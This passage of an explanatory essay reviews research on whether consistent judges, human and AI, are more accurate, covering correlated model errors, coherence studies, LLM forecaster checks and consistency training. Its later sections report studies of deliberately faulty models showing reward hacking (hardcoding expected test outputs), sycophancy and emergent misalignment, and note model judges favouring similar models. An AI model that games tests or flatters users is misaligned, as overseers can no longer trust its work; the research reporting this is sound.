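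Inconsistency protects applicants in this example, just as scattered sentences protected some crack offenders. Creel and Hellman suggest that institutions introduce some randomness, so that a person whom the system underrates still has a chance somewhere. This does little harm in borderline cases, where the system is poor at identifying the better applicant, but more where the system is usually right.

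In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Rishi Bommasani, Creel and colleagues measured how much more often systems fail the same people when they share components. They compared how often every system fails the same person with how often this would happen if the systems failed independently. For example, if two systems each fail 10 per cent of people independently, about 1 per cent of people will be failed by both. If both actually fail 5 per cent, the ratio is 5. Systems trained on the same data reliably had higher ratios. Building systems on the same large pretrained model had mixed effects, which depended partly on how developers adapted the model to each task.

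A later study with many of the same researchers, *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), by Connor Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, examined commercial services that label text, images and speech. Using 11 datasets, they found that some people received wrong results from every service. When one service improved over time, it rarely improved for the people whom all the others also failed.

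A shared system can do harm even if it is more accurate than the judges it replaces. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that firms competing for the same applicants can hire worse people overall if they all use one ranking than if each uses its own, less accurate one. Each firm gains by switching to the more accurate ranking, but a second firm that uses it adds no new information. Using its own judgment, that firm might have found a good candidate whom the shared ranking had placed too low.

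Using different models protects people only if the models make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues compared the answers of more than 350 language models. On one widely used set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Models from the same company or with the same design shared more errors, but so did larger and more accurate models from different companies. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge favours the answers of models that resemble it.

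These results come mostly from questions with known answers, and moral verdicts may behave differently. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) gave personal disputes to seven models, which agreed so little that a person who asked a second model would often have received a different verdict. If later models agree more on such disputes, as they do on factual questions, a second opinion has become less useful as a check.

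## Do more consistent judges turn out to be more accurate?

Edwards and the imagined Caligula show that a consistent judge can be badly wrong, but not how common such judges are. If consistent people and programs tend to be right more often than others, consistency is still a useful sign of accuracy. Researchers have looked for this connection mainly in subjects with agreed answers, such as medical statistics, general knowledge, chess and forecasting, and only rarely in ethics.

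What studies find depends on what they compare. Someone choosing between two judges wants to know whether the more consistent one is usually more accurate. Someone who already has a verdict wants to know whether to trust it more if the judge gives it every time. A developer wants to know whether making a judge more consistent would also make it more accurate. These questions can have different answers. Experienced doctors may give more consistent and more accurate diagnoses than students because they know more, but a student who resolved to repeat every first guess would become more consistent without knowing any more.

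### Economists and a cancer test

*Consistent Bayesians Are No More Accurate Than Non-Bayesians* (Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer, 2016) compares coherence and accuracy in a survey at the American Economic Association's 2006 meeting. An interviewer approached men who looked at least 40 and asked them about prostate cancer and the PSA blood test for it. Of the 133 who answered, 123 were economists. The researchers chose economists because a link between coherence and accuracy ought to be easiest to find among people who know probability theory.

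To measure accuracy, they asked how likely an American man is to be diagnosed with prostate cancer during his life, and how likely to die of it. The published estimates were 17.7 and 2.8 per cent. To measure coherence, they told each respondent that about 5 per cent of men in their fifties without symptoms test positive, and that 2.5 per cent have the cancer. They then asked how likely a man with a positive test is to have cancer, and how likely a man with cancer is to test positive.

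Both answers concern the men who have cancer and test positive. One gives them as a share of the 5 per cent of men who test positive, and the other as a share of the 2.5 per cent who have cancer, so the first must be half the second. Answers of 34 and 68 per cent meet this requirement and match the published estimates, but answers of 10 and 20 per cent also meet it and are far too low.

The 24 perfectly coherent respondents were typically wrong about lifetime risk by a factor of about 3.5, compared with about 2.5 for everyone else, and the two least accurate people in the survey were among them. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, although some other ways of dividing the sample gave a significant difference in the same direction. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2010) therefore overstated the result when they called the coherent respondents "substantially less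 accurate" in *Does consistency predict accuracy of beliefs?*, an earlier version of the paper. Across the 125 men who answered all the questions, the correlation between incoherence and inaccuracy was −0.04, practically zero. The true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.22 and 0.13, so the survey rules out a strong tendency for coherent people to be more accurate, but not a weak one.

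The study's design also made a link between coherence and accuracy unlikely. Berg and colleagues measured the two with separate questions so that neither score would depend on the other. The coherence questions mostly tested reasoning about probabilities, while the accuracy questions tested knowledge of cancer statistics, and a man can easily have one without the other. Many struggled even with the reasoning. Thirty-four economists said that a man with a positive test was more than 50 per cent likely to have cancer, which is impossible if twice as many men test positive as have the disease.

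Incoherence also didn't predict whether a man had taken the test himself, whereas his doctor's influence did. This fits the broader claim in Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig's *How Bad Is Incoherence?* that there is little evidence that incoherence harms people. The survey suggests that, for a moral judge, skill at finding contradictions is no substitute for knowing what matters in a case.

### When coherence is a sign of knowledge

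Coherence is more informative when it is hard to achieve without knowing the answer. Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013) used this to improve the average judgment of a group in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*. *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, a reanalysis of the data by Collins, Mandel and colleagues, reports that 58 psychology students rated how likely four related statements were to be true on each of 60 topics. One set was that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that he was not, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one of the two was.

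Since Armstrong and Aldrin cannot both have been first, the probabilities for the two men should add up to the probability that it was one of them. Suppose Ann knows it was Armstrong. She gives 1 for Armstrong, 0 for Aldrin and 1 for "one of the two", which is coherent. Ben is unsure and gives 0.6, 0.5 and 0.8, which is incoherent because the first two add up to 1.1, not 0.8. The nearest coherent answers to his are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9. The researchers replaced each person's answers with the nearest coherent ones, then gave less weight to people whose answers needed more adjustment.

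With equal weights, Ann and Ben's average probability that it was Armstrong is 0.75. One of the weighting formulas that Collins and colleagues tested gives Ben about a sixth of Ann's weight, which raises the average to about 0.93. If Ann is instead certain that it was Aldrin, she is just as coherent, but the same weighting lowers the average from 0.25 to about 0.08. The method improves a group's judgment only if its coherent members know the answer more often than they are confidently wrong.

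The more consistent students were also more accurate. Karvetski and colleagues reported that the adjustment and the weighting together gave improvements of up to 30 per cent over a simple average. Collins and colleagues isolated the effect of weighting by adjusting everyone's answers first. They simulated groups of up to 100 by drawing repeatedly from the students, and found that weighting reduced the average distance from the truth by up to 21.4 per cent. That was the best result among many combinations of formula, strength and group size, so anyone choosing a combination in advance should expect a smaller reduction.

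Comparing two experiments helps explain why weighting worked. In one, students rated all four statements about a topic in a row. In the other, they went through all the other topics before returning to the same one. Weighting helped more in the second experiment, where coherence was harder to maintain. Students who saw the statements together could give coherent answers without knowing anything about the topic, but after 60 topics, mostly those who knew the answer would still be coherent.

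Collins and colleagues also treated coherence as a personal trait, weighting students by their coherence on the other 59 topics. The gains in accuracy were small in the experiment with widely spaced statements and almost disappeared in the other. A student's coherence about the moon landing was some indication of whether that student knew who landed first, but little indication of how good a judge the student was in general.

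Weighting has also worked outside the classroom. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* reports that weighting about 16,000 people by measures of their likely credibility significantly improved the accuracy of their combined forecasts of the 2008 American presidential election. People who scored in the top 2 per cent for accuracy in a large forecasting tournament were also more coherent than other forecasters. Earlier studies found no consistent correlation between coherence and accuracy, but Collins and colleagues think those studies were too small, and that errors in opposite directions cancelled out in the studies' coherence scores but not in their accuracy scores.

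In some tasks, coherence and accuracy are nearly the same. In four experiments that Collins and colleagues also reanalysed, 2,858 people learned some probabilities about two species of turtle on an imaginary island and had to work out others that followed exactly from Bayes's theorem. A participant who reasoned coherently from the given figures was bound to get the right answer, as is a judge who applies the dog-sitting circle's rule to the right facts. If the rule is in doubt, or the judge has to decide which facts matter, coherence is weaker evidence of accuracy, as it was for the students.

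### Stable answers and popular answers

The psychologist Asher Koriat studied test-retest stability by asking people the same two-choice questions several times. In *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence* (2012), he explains a pattern he had found repeatedly. Individuals are more likely to repeat the answers that most people give, and they give those answers faster and with more confidence, whether or not the answers are right. Stable and confident answers are therefore more accurate on questions that most people get right, and less accurate on questions that most people get wrong.

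Koriat's explanation is that people answer such questions by bringing to mind a few considerations from a stock that is much the same for everyone. Suppose people are asked whether Sydney or Canberra is the capital of Australia, and 60 per cent of the considerations favour Sydney, which is larger and more famous. If each person thinks of seven considerations at random and goes with the majority, 71 per cent will say Sydney. Someone who says Sydney today has a 71 per cent chance of saying it again next week, but someone who correctly says Canberra has only a 29 per cent chance of repeating it. The people who are wrong are therefore more consistent than the people who are right, although they all reach their answers in the same way.

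The considerations a moral judge draws on come largely from upbringing and society. Most people in Huck's town could therefore have given the same wrong verdict on runaway slaves every time, with great confidence.

A similar pattern holds across a single language model's answers to different questions. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models Using Semantic Entropy* (2024), Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues asked models each factual question several times and measured how much the meaning of the answers varied. Answers that varied more were more likely to be wrong, and this measure detected errors better than several other methods. But Farquhar and colleagues noted that it detects arbitrary mistakes, not systematic ones that a model learned in training. Althoubi's later results suggest that this limit matters more for reasoning models, which make fewer mistakes but repeat them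 more.

### Match, predictability and consistency

The lens model, an equation from the psychology of judgment, shows how consistency and accuracy can be related in many ways. Researchers based it on Egon Brunswik's earlier comparison of a judge to someone looking at the world through a lens of clues.

Suppose the dog-sitting circle has had many disputes like Tom and Maria's, and that each has a right amount of compensation. A judge decides each one from a few clues, such as how late the cancellation came, how much the promise-breaker gained and how much the other person lost. A statistician then finds two formulas that give each clue a weight. One predicts the right amount as well as possible, and the other predicts the judge's verdicts as well as possible. Three correlations follow:

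- *predictability* is the correlation between the right amounts and the formula that predicts them;
- *consistency* is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the formula that imitates the judge;
- *match* is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions, which is high if the judge gives the clues about the right relative weights.

Accuracy here is the correlation between the verdicts and the right amounts. It is roughly the product of consistency, match and predictability. If each is 0.8, accuracy is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.51. Making the judge perfectly consistent raises it to 0.64. The table shows the effect of the same increase in consistency on judges with a different match, with predictability still 0.8.

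| Match between judge and world | Accuracy with consistency at 0.8 | Accuracy with perfect consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.8 | −0.51 | −0.64 |

Consistency magnifies any existing connection between a judge's principles and the right answers. It doesn't improve accuracy when there is no connection, and it makes a judge less accurate if they interpret the clues wrongly, for instance by awarding more money when the promise-breaker gained less. Accuracy here is a correlation, so constant errors don't affect it, and a judge who always awards exactly 20 euros too little has a perfect score.

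The full equation also has a term for anything the judge notices that the formulas leave out. If Maria cancelled because her own dog was dying, a good judge may depart from the usual weights, which lowers the judge's measured consistency. With all three correlations at 0.8, the judge is more accurate than the perfectly consistent formula if the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained is above about 0.36. Removing every departure from a judge's usual formula therefore removes good exceptions as well as lapses of attention.

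*Determinants of Linear Judgment* (Natalia Karelaia and Robin Hogarth, 2008) covers five decades of such research, with 249 tasks from 86 articles. Match, predictability and consistency each averaged about 0.8, and accuracy averaged about 0.56, close to the product of those three. People usually weigh the clues in these tasks roughly correctly, so more consistency would usually make them more accurate.

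Lewis Goldberg tested this in *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970). Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had judged from personality-test profiles whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg replaced each psychologist with the formula that best imitated that psychologist's judgments. On average, the psychologists' judgments correlated 0.28 with the patients' diagnoses, and the formulas' predictions correlated 0.31. The formulas used no information that the psychologists lacked, so this small gain came from consistency. In a 1974 article, Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan noted that a formula fitted to the diagnoses themselves reached 0.46, so most of the possible improvement would come from weighing the test results better.

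To calculate match, a researcher has to compare the judge's answers with the right ones, and nobody can look up the right amount for a dispute like Tom and Maria's.

### Chess programs and forecasts

Researchers can test a machine for contradictions even when they don't know the right answers. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) did this in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* for decisions that people cannot easily grade. They began with Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any human and rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win).

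Turning a chessboard by 90 degrees or mirroring it does not change who is winning if there are no pawns and castling is impossible. On 200,000 such positions, these changes moved the chess engine Leela's evaluation by more than 0.05 in 20.2 per cent of cases, but by more than 0.5 in only 0.09 per cent. In another position, from a game between masters, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68 per cent and recommended a move, but its estimate fell to zero after Black made that move.

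In this test, Leela became more consistent as it got stronger, but only slowly. When Fluri and colleagues let it examine eight times as many continuations, which makes it play better, the number of contradictions fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6. Deliberately searching for positions that would expose contradictions turned up as many as nine times more of them than testing random positions. A judge can therefore be much more accurate than any human and still contradict itself in ways a beginner would notice. A low rate of contradiction on ordinary cases also doesn't guarantee a low rate on unusual ones.

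Fluri and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which have long since been superseded. The models sometimes forecast a worse sporting record for a later year than for an earlier one, which is impossible. In simulated bail decisions, GPT-3.5 was sometimes more likely to grant a suspect bail after the researchers added crimes to the suspect's record. The bail test comes close to testing moral judgment, and people can accept it without agreeing on who deserves bail, as long as they agree that a longer criminal record is not a reason for leniency.

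Unlike the work above, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measured how well consistency predicts accuracy across models, using questions about real events whose outcomes had since become known. It tested eight language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, with and without instructions to reason step by step. One set of questions came from prediction websites, and another model wrote a second set from news articles. All the events happened after the models' training data ended.

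The researchers measured a model's incoherence by how much a bettor could be sure of winning if the model offered bets at its own probabilities. If a model gives both main parties a 60 per cent chance of winning the same election, a bettor can bet against both and profit whoever wins. The researchers measured inaccuracy by squared error. A positive number in the table means that the models with more coherent forecasts were also more accurate.

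| What the forecasts had to satisfy | Correlation, prediction-website questions | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|
| The chance of A, times the chance of B if A happens, equals the chance of both | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The chance of both A and B fits the separate chances of A and of B | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| A question and its paraphrase get the same forecast | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| The chances of A and of not-A add up to 100 per cent | 0.60 | −0.36 |
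| The chance of A or B fits the separate chances of A and of B | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

A correlation of 0.92 is very high, but it was the best of ten checks on one of two sets of questions. Paleka and colleagues also caution that they tested only a few models, and that better models may simply be both more coherent and better at forecasting. For comparison, they correlated forecasting accuracy with the models' results on a university-level exam and got 0.55 for the prediction-website questions and 0.38 for the news questions, a little lower than for the ten checks combined. Coherence may therefore be linked to forecasting accuracy in a way that general ability isn't, but with so few models, differences this small could easily be chance.

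A forecaster who always reports the opposite probability, 20 per cent instead of 80, passes the paraphrase and negation checks perfectly, like the inverted judge who reverses every verdict. So does one who answers 50 per cent to everything. The conditional check catches both forecasters. If the true chances are 80 per cent for A and 50 per cent for B given A, the chance of both A and B is 40 per cent. The inverted forecaster gives 20, 50 and 60, but 50 per cent of 20 is 10, not 60. This may partly explain why the conditional check tracked accuracy better, though the "or" check would also catch an inverted forecaster and tracked accuracy worst of the five on the prediction-website questions.

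*Empirical Assessment of Expertise* (2003), by David Weiss and James Shanteau, proposes a score for expertise that doesn't reward judges for giving the same answer to everything. The score divides how much a judge's verdicts differ between cases by how much they differ when the same case is repeated. A forecaster who always answers 50 per cent gets no credit. But reversing all of a forecaster's answers, so that 80 per cent becomes 20, leaves the score unchanged.

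The correlations also don't show whether a model becomes more accurate when it becomes more coherent. Paleka and colleagues built a program that adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to remove contradictions. The forecasts became more coherent on the checks the program used, but did not reliably become more accurate. The models' coherence, like the students' coherence about the moon landing, may have been mostly a by-product of what they already knew.

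### Tests on moral questions

The best-known comparison for moral questions is by Bonagiri and colleagues, who measured models' consistency under paraphrase by comparing the rules of thumb behind their answers. They concluded that accuracy and consistency are "independent problems". But their moral questions had no answer key, so they didn't measure accuracy on them. Instead, they compared nine models on two other tests with right answers, using the same consistency score. TruthfulQA has questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions. In HellaSwag, models choose which of four continuations of a short passage makes sense.

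Neither correlation was statistically significant, but nine models are too few to rule one out. The published scores imply a correlation of about 0.28 for TruthfulQA and about 0.62 for HellaSwag. With nine models, a correlation must exceed about 0.67 to be significant by the usual standard, so the HellaSwag result is just below the threshold. The HellaSwag data are compatible with anything from no link between consistency and accuracy to a very strong one.

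The more consistent models were not always more accurate. On TruthfulQA, Falcon was the most consistent model, with a score of 0.58, but it was right only 34 per cent of the time. Mistral was the most accurate, at 57 per cent, with a consistency score of 0.42. On HellaSwag, accuracy across five versions of OPT rose from 31 to 71 per cent as model size increased from 125 million to 13 billion parameters, while consistency fell slightly, from 0.16 to 0.15. Much of the overall correlation on HellaSwag therefore comes from differences between families of models. The later families were trained to follow instructions, which could have made them both more consistent and more accurate.

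Harsh Raj and colleagues (2023) also found little or no correlation on TruthfulQA between a model's accuracy and how consistently it answers paraphrased questions, as Paleka and colleagues note. Koriat's results suggest why the link would be weaker on TruthfulQA than on HellaSwag. Popular misconceptions appear many times in the human writing a model is trained on, so the model may repeat them however a question is worded. On common-sense questions, the popular answer is usually right, so a model that reliably repeats it will be both consistent and accurate. This explanation fits the pattern, but two tests and nine models are not enough to confirm it.

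Moral questions probably include both kinds. Nearly everyone agrees that it is wrong to steal from a friend, and a model that always gives this answer is very likely right every time. On questions where the common view is mistaken, as it was about slavery in Huck's town, a model that has learned that view will be wrong more often the more consistently it follows it.

On a tenth of Bonagiri and colleagues' moral questions, GPT-3.5 was slightly more consistent than GPT-4 (0.48 versus 0.44), although GPT-4 was the more capable model on most tests. These scores don't directly measure which model gave better moral answers. GPT-4's answers may have varied more because it was responding to details that the paraphrases had altered, or because it had more ways of explaining the same view.

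Disagreement between models limits how accurate they can be on average, and this limit can be calculated without an answer key. If each dispute has a single right answer, two models that disagree on 40 per cent of disputes can't both be right on those, so their average accuracy is at most 80 per cent, even if each model always repeats its own verdicts. Sachdeva and van Nuenen's models also disagreed on the forum disputes, which limits those models' average accuracy in the same way.

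## What happens when a model is trained to be more consistent?

To test whether greater consistency makes a judge more accurate, researchers have to change a judge's consistency and measure its accuracy before and after. This is difficult with people, but developers can train a language model to give more consistent answers, and several groups have measured what else changes when they do.

### Training without correct answers

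Developers usually train a model on questions with correct answers, adjusting its parameters until it gives those answers more often. Consistency training uses the model's own answers instead, so nobody needs to know the correct ones. Suppose a developer has thousands of disputes like Tom and Maria's but no verdicts on them. She asks the model about each dispute in five wordings. If it answers "pay" four times and "need not pay" once, she trains it to answer "pay" under all five. She could also reward each answer for resembling the others. Or she could describe the dispute neutrally, record the model's verdict, and train the model to give the same verdict when Maria adds that she thinks an apology is enough.

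*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, gives a general description of these methods. Training reduces the average distance between a model's outputs, or its internal states, under two conditions, such as two wordings or two random samples. The developer chooses the conditions, what to compare and how to measure the distance, so training a model to ignore wording may have no effect on its tendency to side with the user.

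A model that answers "pay" to every dispute meets the goal of consistency perfectly, because its outputs never differ. Developers can guard against this with a penalty for changing too much from the original model.

If training only made a model always give its usual verdict, a model like Emil would become more accurate and one like Dora less accurate, by the arithmetic already given for them. But training adjusts parameters that the model uses for everything, so it can also change which verdict is usual and how the model behaves on questions that weren't part of the training.

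### Gains on factual questions

The most favourable results come from factual questions. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025), by researchers at Capital One and the University of Maryland, concerns systems that look up documents before answering. Rewording a question can change which documents the system finds and how the model reads them.

The researchers had another model write six paraphrases of each question. The model in training answered each paraphrase four times, and each answer earned a reward for sharing words with answers to the other paraphrases. With this reward alone, a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, gave answers that agreed across two paraphrases of a trivia question 79 per cent of the time, up from 73. The share of its answers that exactly matched the correct one rose from 42 to 51.5 per cent. Rewarding only correct answers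 gave 54 per cent, and rewarding both correctness and agreement gave 60.

The rise in exact matches probably overstates how much the model learned. A looser measure, which counts any reply that contains the right answer, rose only from 58 to 59 per cent. The model may mostly have learned to reply more briefly, since extra words lower the overlap between replies. The training also made some use of the correct answers, because the model that wrote the paraphrases for the trivia questions could see them. Without them, some paraphrases had turned into different questions.

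On questions that need longer answers, the paraphrases did not depend on correct answers, and the results were mixed. Another model judged whether each reply was right. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 74 to 78 per cent on requests for simple explanations and fell from 61 to 59 per cent on questions people had typed into a search engine. The researchers give no margins of error, so either change could be due to chance. Qwen improved from 38 to 58 per cent on the requests for explanations, but it had already reached 52 per cent before this training when the researchers allowed a little randomness in its replies.

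Consistency rose in all of these tests, and accuracy never fell by much. The researchers suggest that right answers recur across paraphrases because the documents support them, while invented answers vary. Rewarding agreement would then favour the right answers, as voting among answers does in mathematics. It would help less with a choice between "pay" and "need not pay", where wrong answers have less room to vary.

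They also tested whether the model had merely learned safe stock replies, which would probably have failed on a kind of question it had not trained on. A model trained on the search questions kept its original accuracy of 74 per cent on the requests for explanations, and was more consistent on them than before. A model trained on the requests for explanations was 57 per cent accurate on the search questions, compared with 61 per cent for the untrained model.

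The researchers accept that the method can make some wrong answers consistent, but argue that this is still better than being wrong and inconsistent. A person who relies on the answers may disagree, because she would know from two contradictory replies that something is wrong. The researchers themselves note that a consistently wrong system may seem more authoritative.

Another favourable result depends more directly on correct answers. In *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance*, Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to paraphrase questions, answer the paraphrases, and then choose the best answer to each from a list that included the known correct one. They trained smaller models on the results. Human raters judged 49.9 per cent of Llama 2 7B Chat's answers correct before training, 52.3 per cent after ordinary training without the guided answers, and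 53.1 per cent after training with them. The guided answers made a larger difference to how often the model answered both questions in a pair of paraphrases correctly. It did so 34.7 per cent of the time, compared with about 32.5 per cent both before training and after ordinary training.

### Finding answers that fit together

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, uses coherence across different questions rather than invariance across paraphrases. Their method, internal coherence maximization, starts with a set of claims that nobody has marked true or false and a pretrained model, which has learned to predict text but has not been trained on the task. It looks for the labels that best meet two requirements: each label should be easy for the model to predict from all the others, and no labels should contradict one another. Predictability alone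 is not enough, because marking every claim "true" would make every label predictable. The ban on contradictions rules out that solution if, for example, two claims give different answers to the same sum.

In a version for large collections, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The model labels every claim, and a program resolves contradictions by choosing the labels the model finds most probable.
2. The program divides the claims into groups at random, but keeps logically connected claims together.
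3. For each group, a copy of the model trains on the labels of all the other groups and then relabels the claims in this one. The program again resolves any contradictions.
4. The program merges the new labels, the model trains on them, and the cycle starts again.

Suppose the claims are verdicts on 1,000 disputes. If a copy of the model learns from 900 of them that people who break promises for profit must pay, it will probably change the occasional verdict among the other 100 that lets such a person off. This is close to how a judge seeks reflective equilibrium, except that the program never states a principle or checks whether a conflicting verdict might be the better one.

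Wen and colleagues tested the method on judging solutions to mathematics problems, identifying popular misconceptions in TruthfulQA, and choosing the more helpful of two replies. Models trained on its labels did about as well as models trained on correct ones. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reports that several related methods have also matched training on correct labels, and offers an explanation. It defines coherence as the joint probability a model gives to all its behaviours. The most coherent set of answers is the one with the shortest description, given the pretrained model's probabilities. Preferring that set keeps a model from adopting an elaborate pattern that happens to fit a few examples, much as preferring simple theories does in science.

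On this explanation, the pretrained model already had the information about right answers, because it had learned from a vast amount of human writing. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* therefore calls the search for coherence unsupervised, but the whole process, including pretraining, semi-supervised. The method brings out what a model has already learned and applies it more evenly. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't work for concepts that aren't salient to the pretrained model.

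For moral questions, this means that the labels will follow whichever view of right and wrong is most natural for the pretrained model. Krestnikov's small models, which learned from a coherent false rule alongside the true one, did not favor the true rule, so consistency training would have had no such tendency to bring out. The TruthfulQA result is more encouraging because it suggests that a large model can distinguish many common misconceptions from the truth. But human writing contains many explicit corrections of factual misconceptions, and it may contain few corrections of a moral error that nearly everyone shares.

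### Why a consistency test can find the wrong feature

In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues proposed an earlier method, which trains a small program, called a probe, to estimate how likely a claim is to be true from a language model's internal activity rather than its answers. They had no correct answers to train the probe on, so they used a consistency test. The model reads two versions of each question, one ending in "yes" and one ending in "no", and the probe gives each version a probability of being true. The two probabilities should add up to 1, and one of them should be close to 1, so that the probe can't pass by always giving one half.

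In 2023, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* that a probe can also pass this test by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions a dog. The probe could give 1 to the "yes" version and 0 to the "no" version of every question that mentions a dog, and the reverse for every other question. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and the probe is always certain, so its score is perfect. Yet if a question said that Tom had asked Maria to look after a dog, and ended "Does Maria owe Tom the money?", changing the dog to a cat would reverse the probe's answer.

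The proof covers more than the inverted judge. It shows that this test can't distinguish the truth from anything else that divides questions into two groups. But a probe can find only features that the model's internal activity represents, and Burns and colleagues had hoped that truth would be one of the few that passed the test. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also ran experiments, and when they added the opinion of a character named Alice to each question, the probe could learn to predict her opinion instead of the right answer.

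Internal coherence maximization uses more information than this test, because it also measures how well a pretrained model can predict the labels. That rules out many arbitrary features, but it might not rule out one such as "what most people would say" or "what the person asking hopes to hear", which a language model represents well and which often matches the truth.

### Training a small model to argue well

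In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (October 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind trained Gemma-4 4B, a small open model, to produce good arguments about moral dilemmas, on the theory that a model that argues better will also judge better.

A larger model extracted 185 conflicts between two duties from *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*, and translated them into formal logic. A logic program then kept the 156 in which a person could fulfil either duty but not both. The model being trained argued each dilemma from five ethical standpoints, such as utilitarianism and virtue ethics, and wrote eight answers each time. The same model then compared all 28 pairs of answers in both orders, and a preference that reversed with the order counted as a tie. Training made the model more likely to write answers like the winners.

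Training rewarded the model for the quality of its arguments, as scored by the model itself, and not for consistency. It did not give the model the correct verdicts. The experiment therefore tests whether accuracy also improves when consistency improves as a by-product.

The researchers then tested the model on material it had not trained on. They reversed the order of the two options in ambiguous dilemmas. They gave it posts from people seeking advice, each in a version from either side of the conflict, and counted how often it sided with the narrator both times. They also counted how often it accepted the user's framing of a problem, and how often it picked the right moral for a fable from five options. For comparison, they showed the untrained model four worked examples before each question, either chosen to discourage these faults or picked at random. The table gives percentages.

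| | Before training | After training | Four chosen examples, no training | Four random examples, no training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict flips when the options change places | 14.3 | 6.6 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| Sides with the narrator in both versions | 45.3 | 44.0 | 26.8 | 48.8 |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2 | 7.5 | 29.0 | 81.4 |
| Picks the right moral of a fable | 56.5 | 53.4 | no comparable test | no comparable test |

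Training more than halved the flips, but the model sided with the narrator about as often as before and accepted the user's framing more often. Its score on the fables fell by 3.1 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 4.8, so the fall is probably not due to which fables the researchers happened to use. Part of it could still come from the model giving defensible answers that differ from the single moral the test accepts.

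The figures for framing are less certain because the model scored its own replies. When a larger model scored the same replies, it classed 54.3 per cent as accepting the user's framing before training and 58.6 per cent afterwards. Both sets of scores show that acceptance rose, but the two models applied very different standards for what counts as acceptance.

The model's style may explain much of this. During training it used "must" and "should" more, and "because" and "though" less. The share of advice that avoided a direct answer fell from 25.5 to 6.2 per cent. A more decisive model starts further from the cut-off between the two options, so changing their order flips its verdict less often, but the verdict may still be wrong. The researchers suggest that the model accepts framing more often for a similar reason. A model that has learned to reach a verdict needs premises, and those in the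 user's message are the easiest to use.

The gain in consistency also did not carry over from giving verdicts to comparing arguments. Before and after training, the researchers had the model judge which of two arguments written by people was better. When it settled on an answer, it agreed with human raters as often as before. But its preference reversed when the order of the arguments was switched in 38.5 per cent of pairs, up from 29.9 per cent before training.

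The four worked examples can make a model largely insensitive to order with less effort than training takes. Even random examples reduced the flips to 4.3 per cent, but with them the model accepted the user's framing four times out of five. The chosen examples also made the model side with the narrator less often, which training had not done. But with them the model declared 32 of 587 clear-cut dilemmas impossible to resolve, compared with 5 without them.

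The researchers trained only one small model, once in each setting, so their confidence intervals measure variation between test questions but not between training runs. They also ran two variants, one using dilemmas invented by a model and one that also trained the model's private reasoning. In both, flips fell by about as much as in the main run, siding with the narrator didn't fall, and accuracy on the fables didn't fully recover. All three runs used the model as its own judge, so we can't tell whether an independent judge would have led to better verdicts.

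### Training models that already have a fault

The Google DeepMind model had the ordinary weaknesses of a small model. Africa and Mani tested consistency training on models with a known, serious fault. They fine-tuned seven open models, of 7 to 70 billion parameters, to produce 108 faulty ones. Each faulty model then generated new training answers under a consistency method, and they trained it on those answers. They measured how common the fault was before and after this training.

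They gave the models four kinds of fault:

- *Reward hacking* is gaming a test instead of doing the task, for example by writing a program that contains the expected outputs.
- *Emergent misalignment* is broad misbehaviour that follows from narrow training, for example on risky financial advice.
- *Sycophancy* here meant agreeing with a user's wrong answer. In training, users proposed the greatest common divisor of two numbers, always correctly, and the model confirmed it. In the test, a user might say that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8, when it is 6.
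- *Spurious correlation* is reliance on an accidental pattern, such as a link between restaurant reviews that mention ambience and a certain score.

Researchers compared seven methods. In five of them, the model writes answers and is then trained on them. Depending on the method, it keeps the most probable of three answers, lets a separate model pick from answers generated in different ways, keeps an answer only if it matches one in another format, revises a first draft, or attaches its own score to each answer. The other two methods train the model to respond the same way to a neutral question and to a version that includes a cue, such as the user's opinion. One matches the words of the answer, and the other matches the model's internal activity.

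The table shows how often the fault became less common across all the methods, and how much the two cue methods changed it.

| Fault | Runs in which the fault became less common | Average change, matching answers | Average change, matching internal activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −48.5 points | −55.2 points |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.5 points | −17.2 points |
| Spurious correlation | 50% | −13.2 points | +9.5 points |
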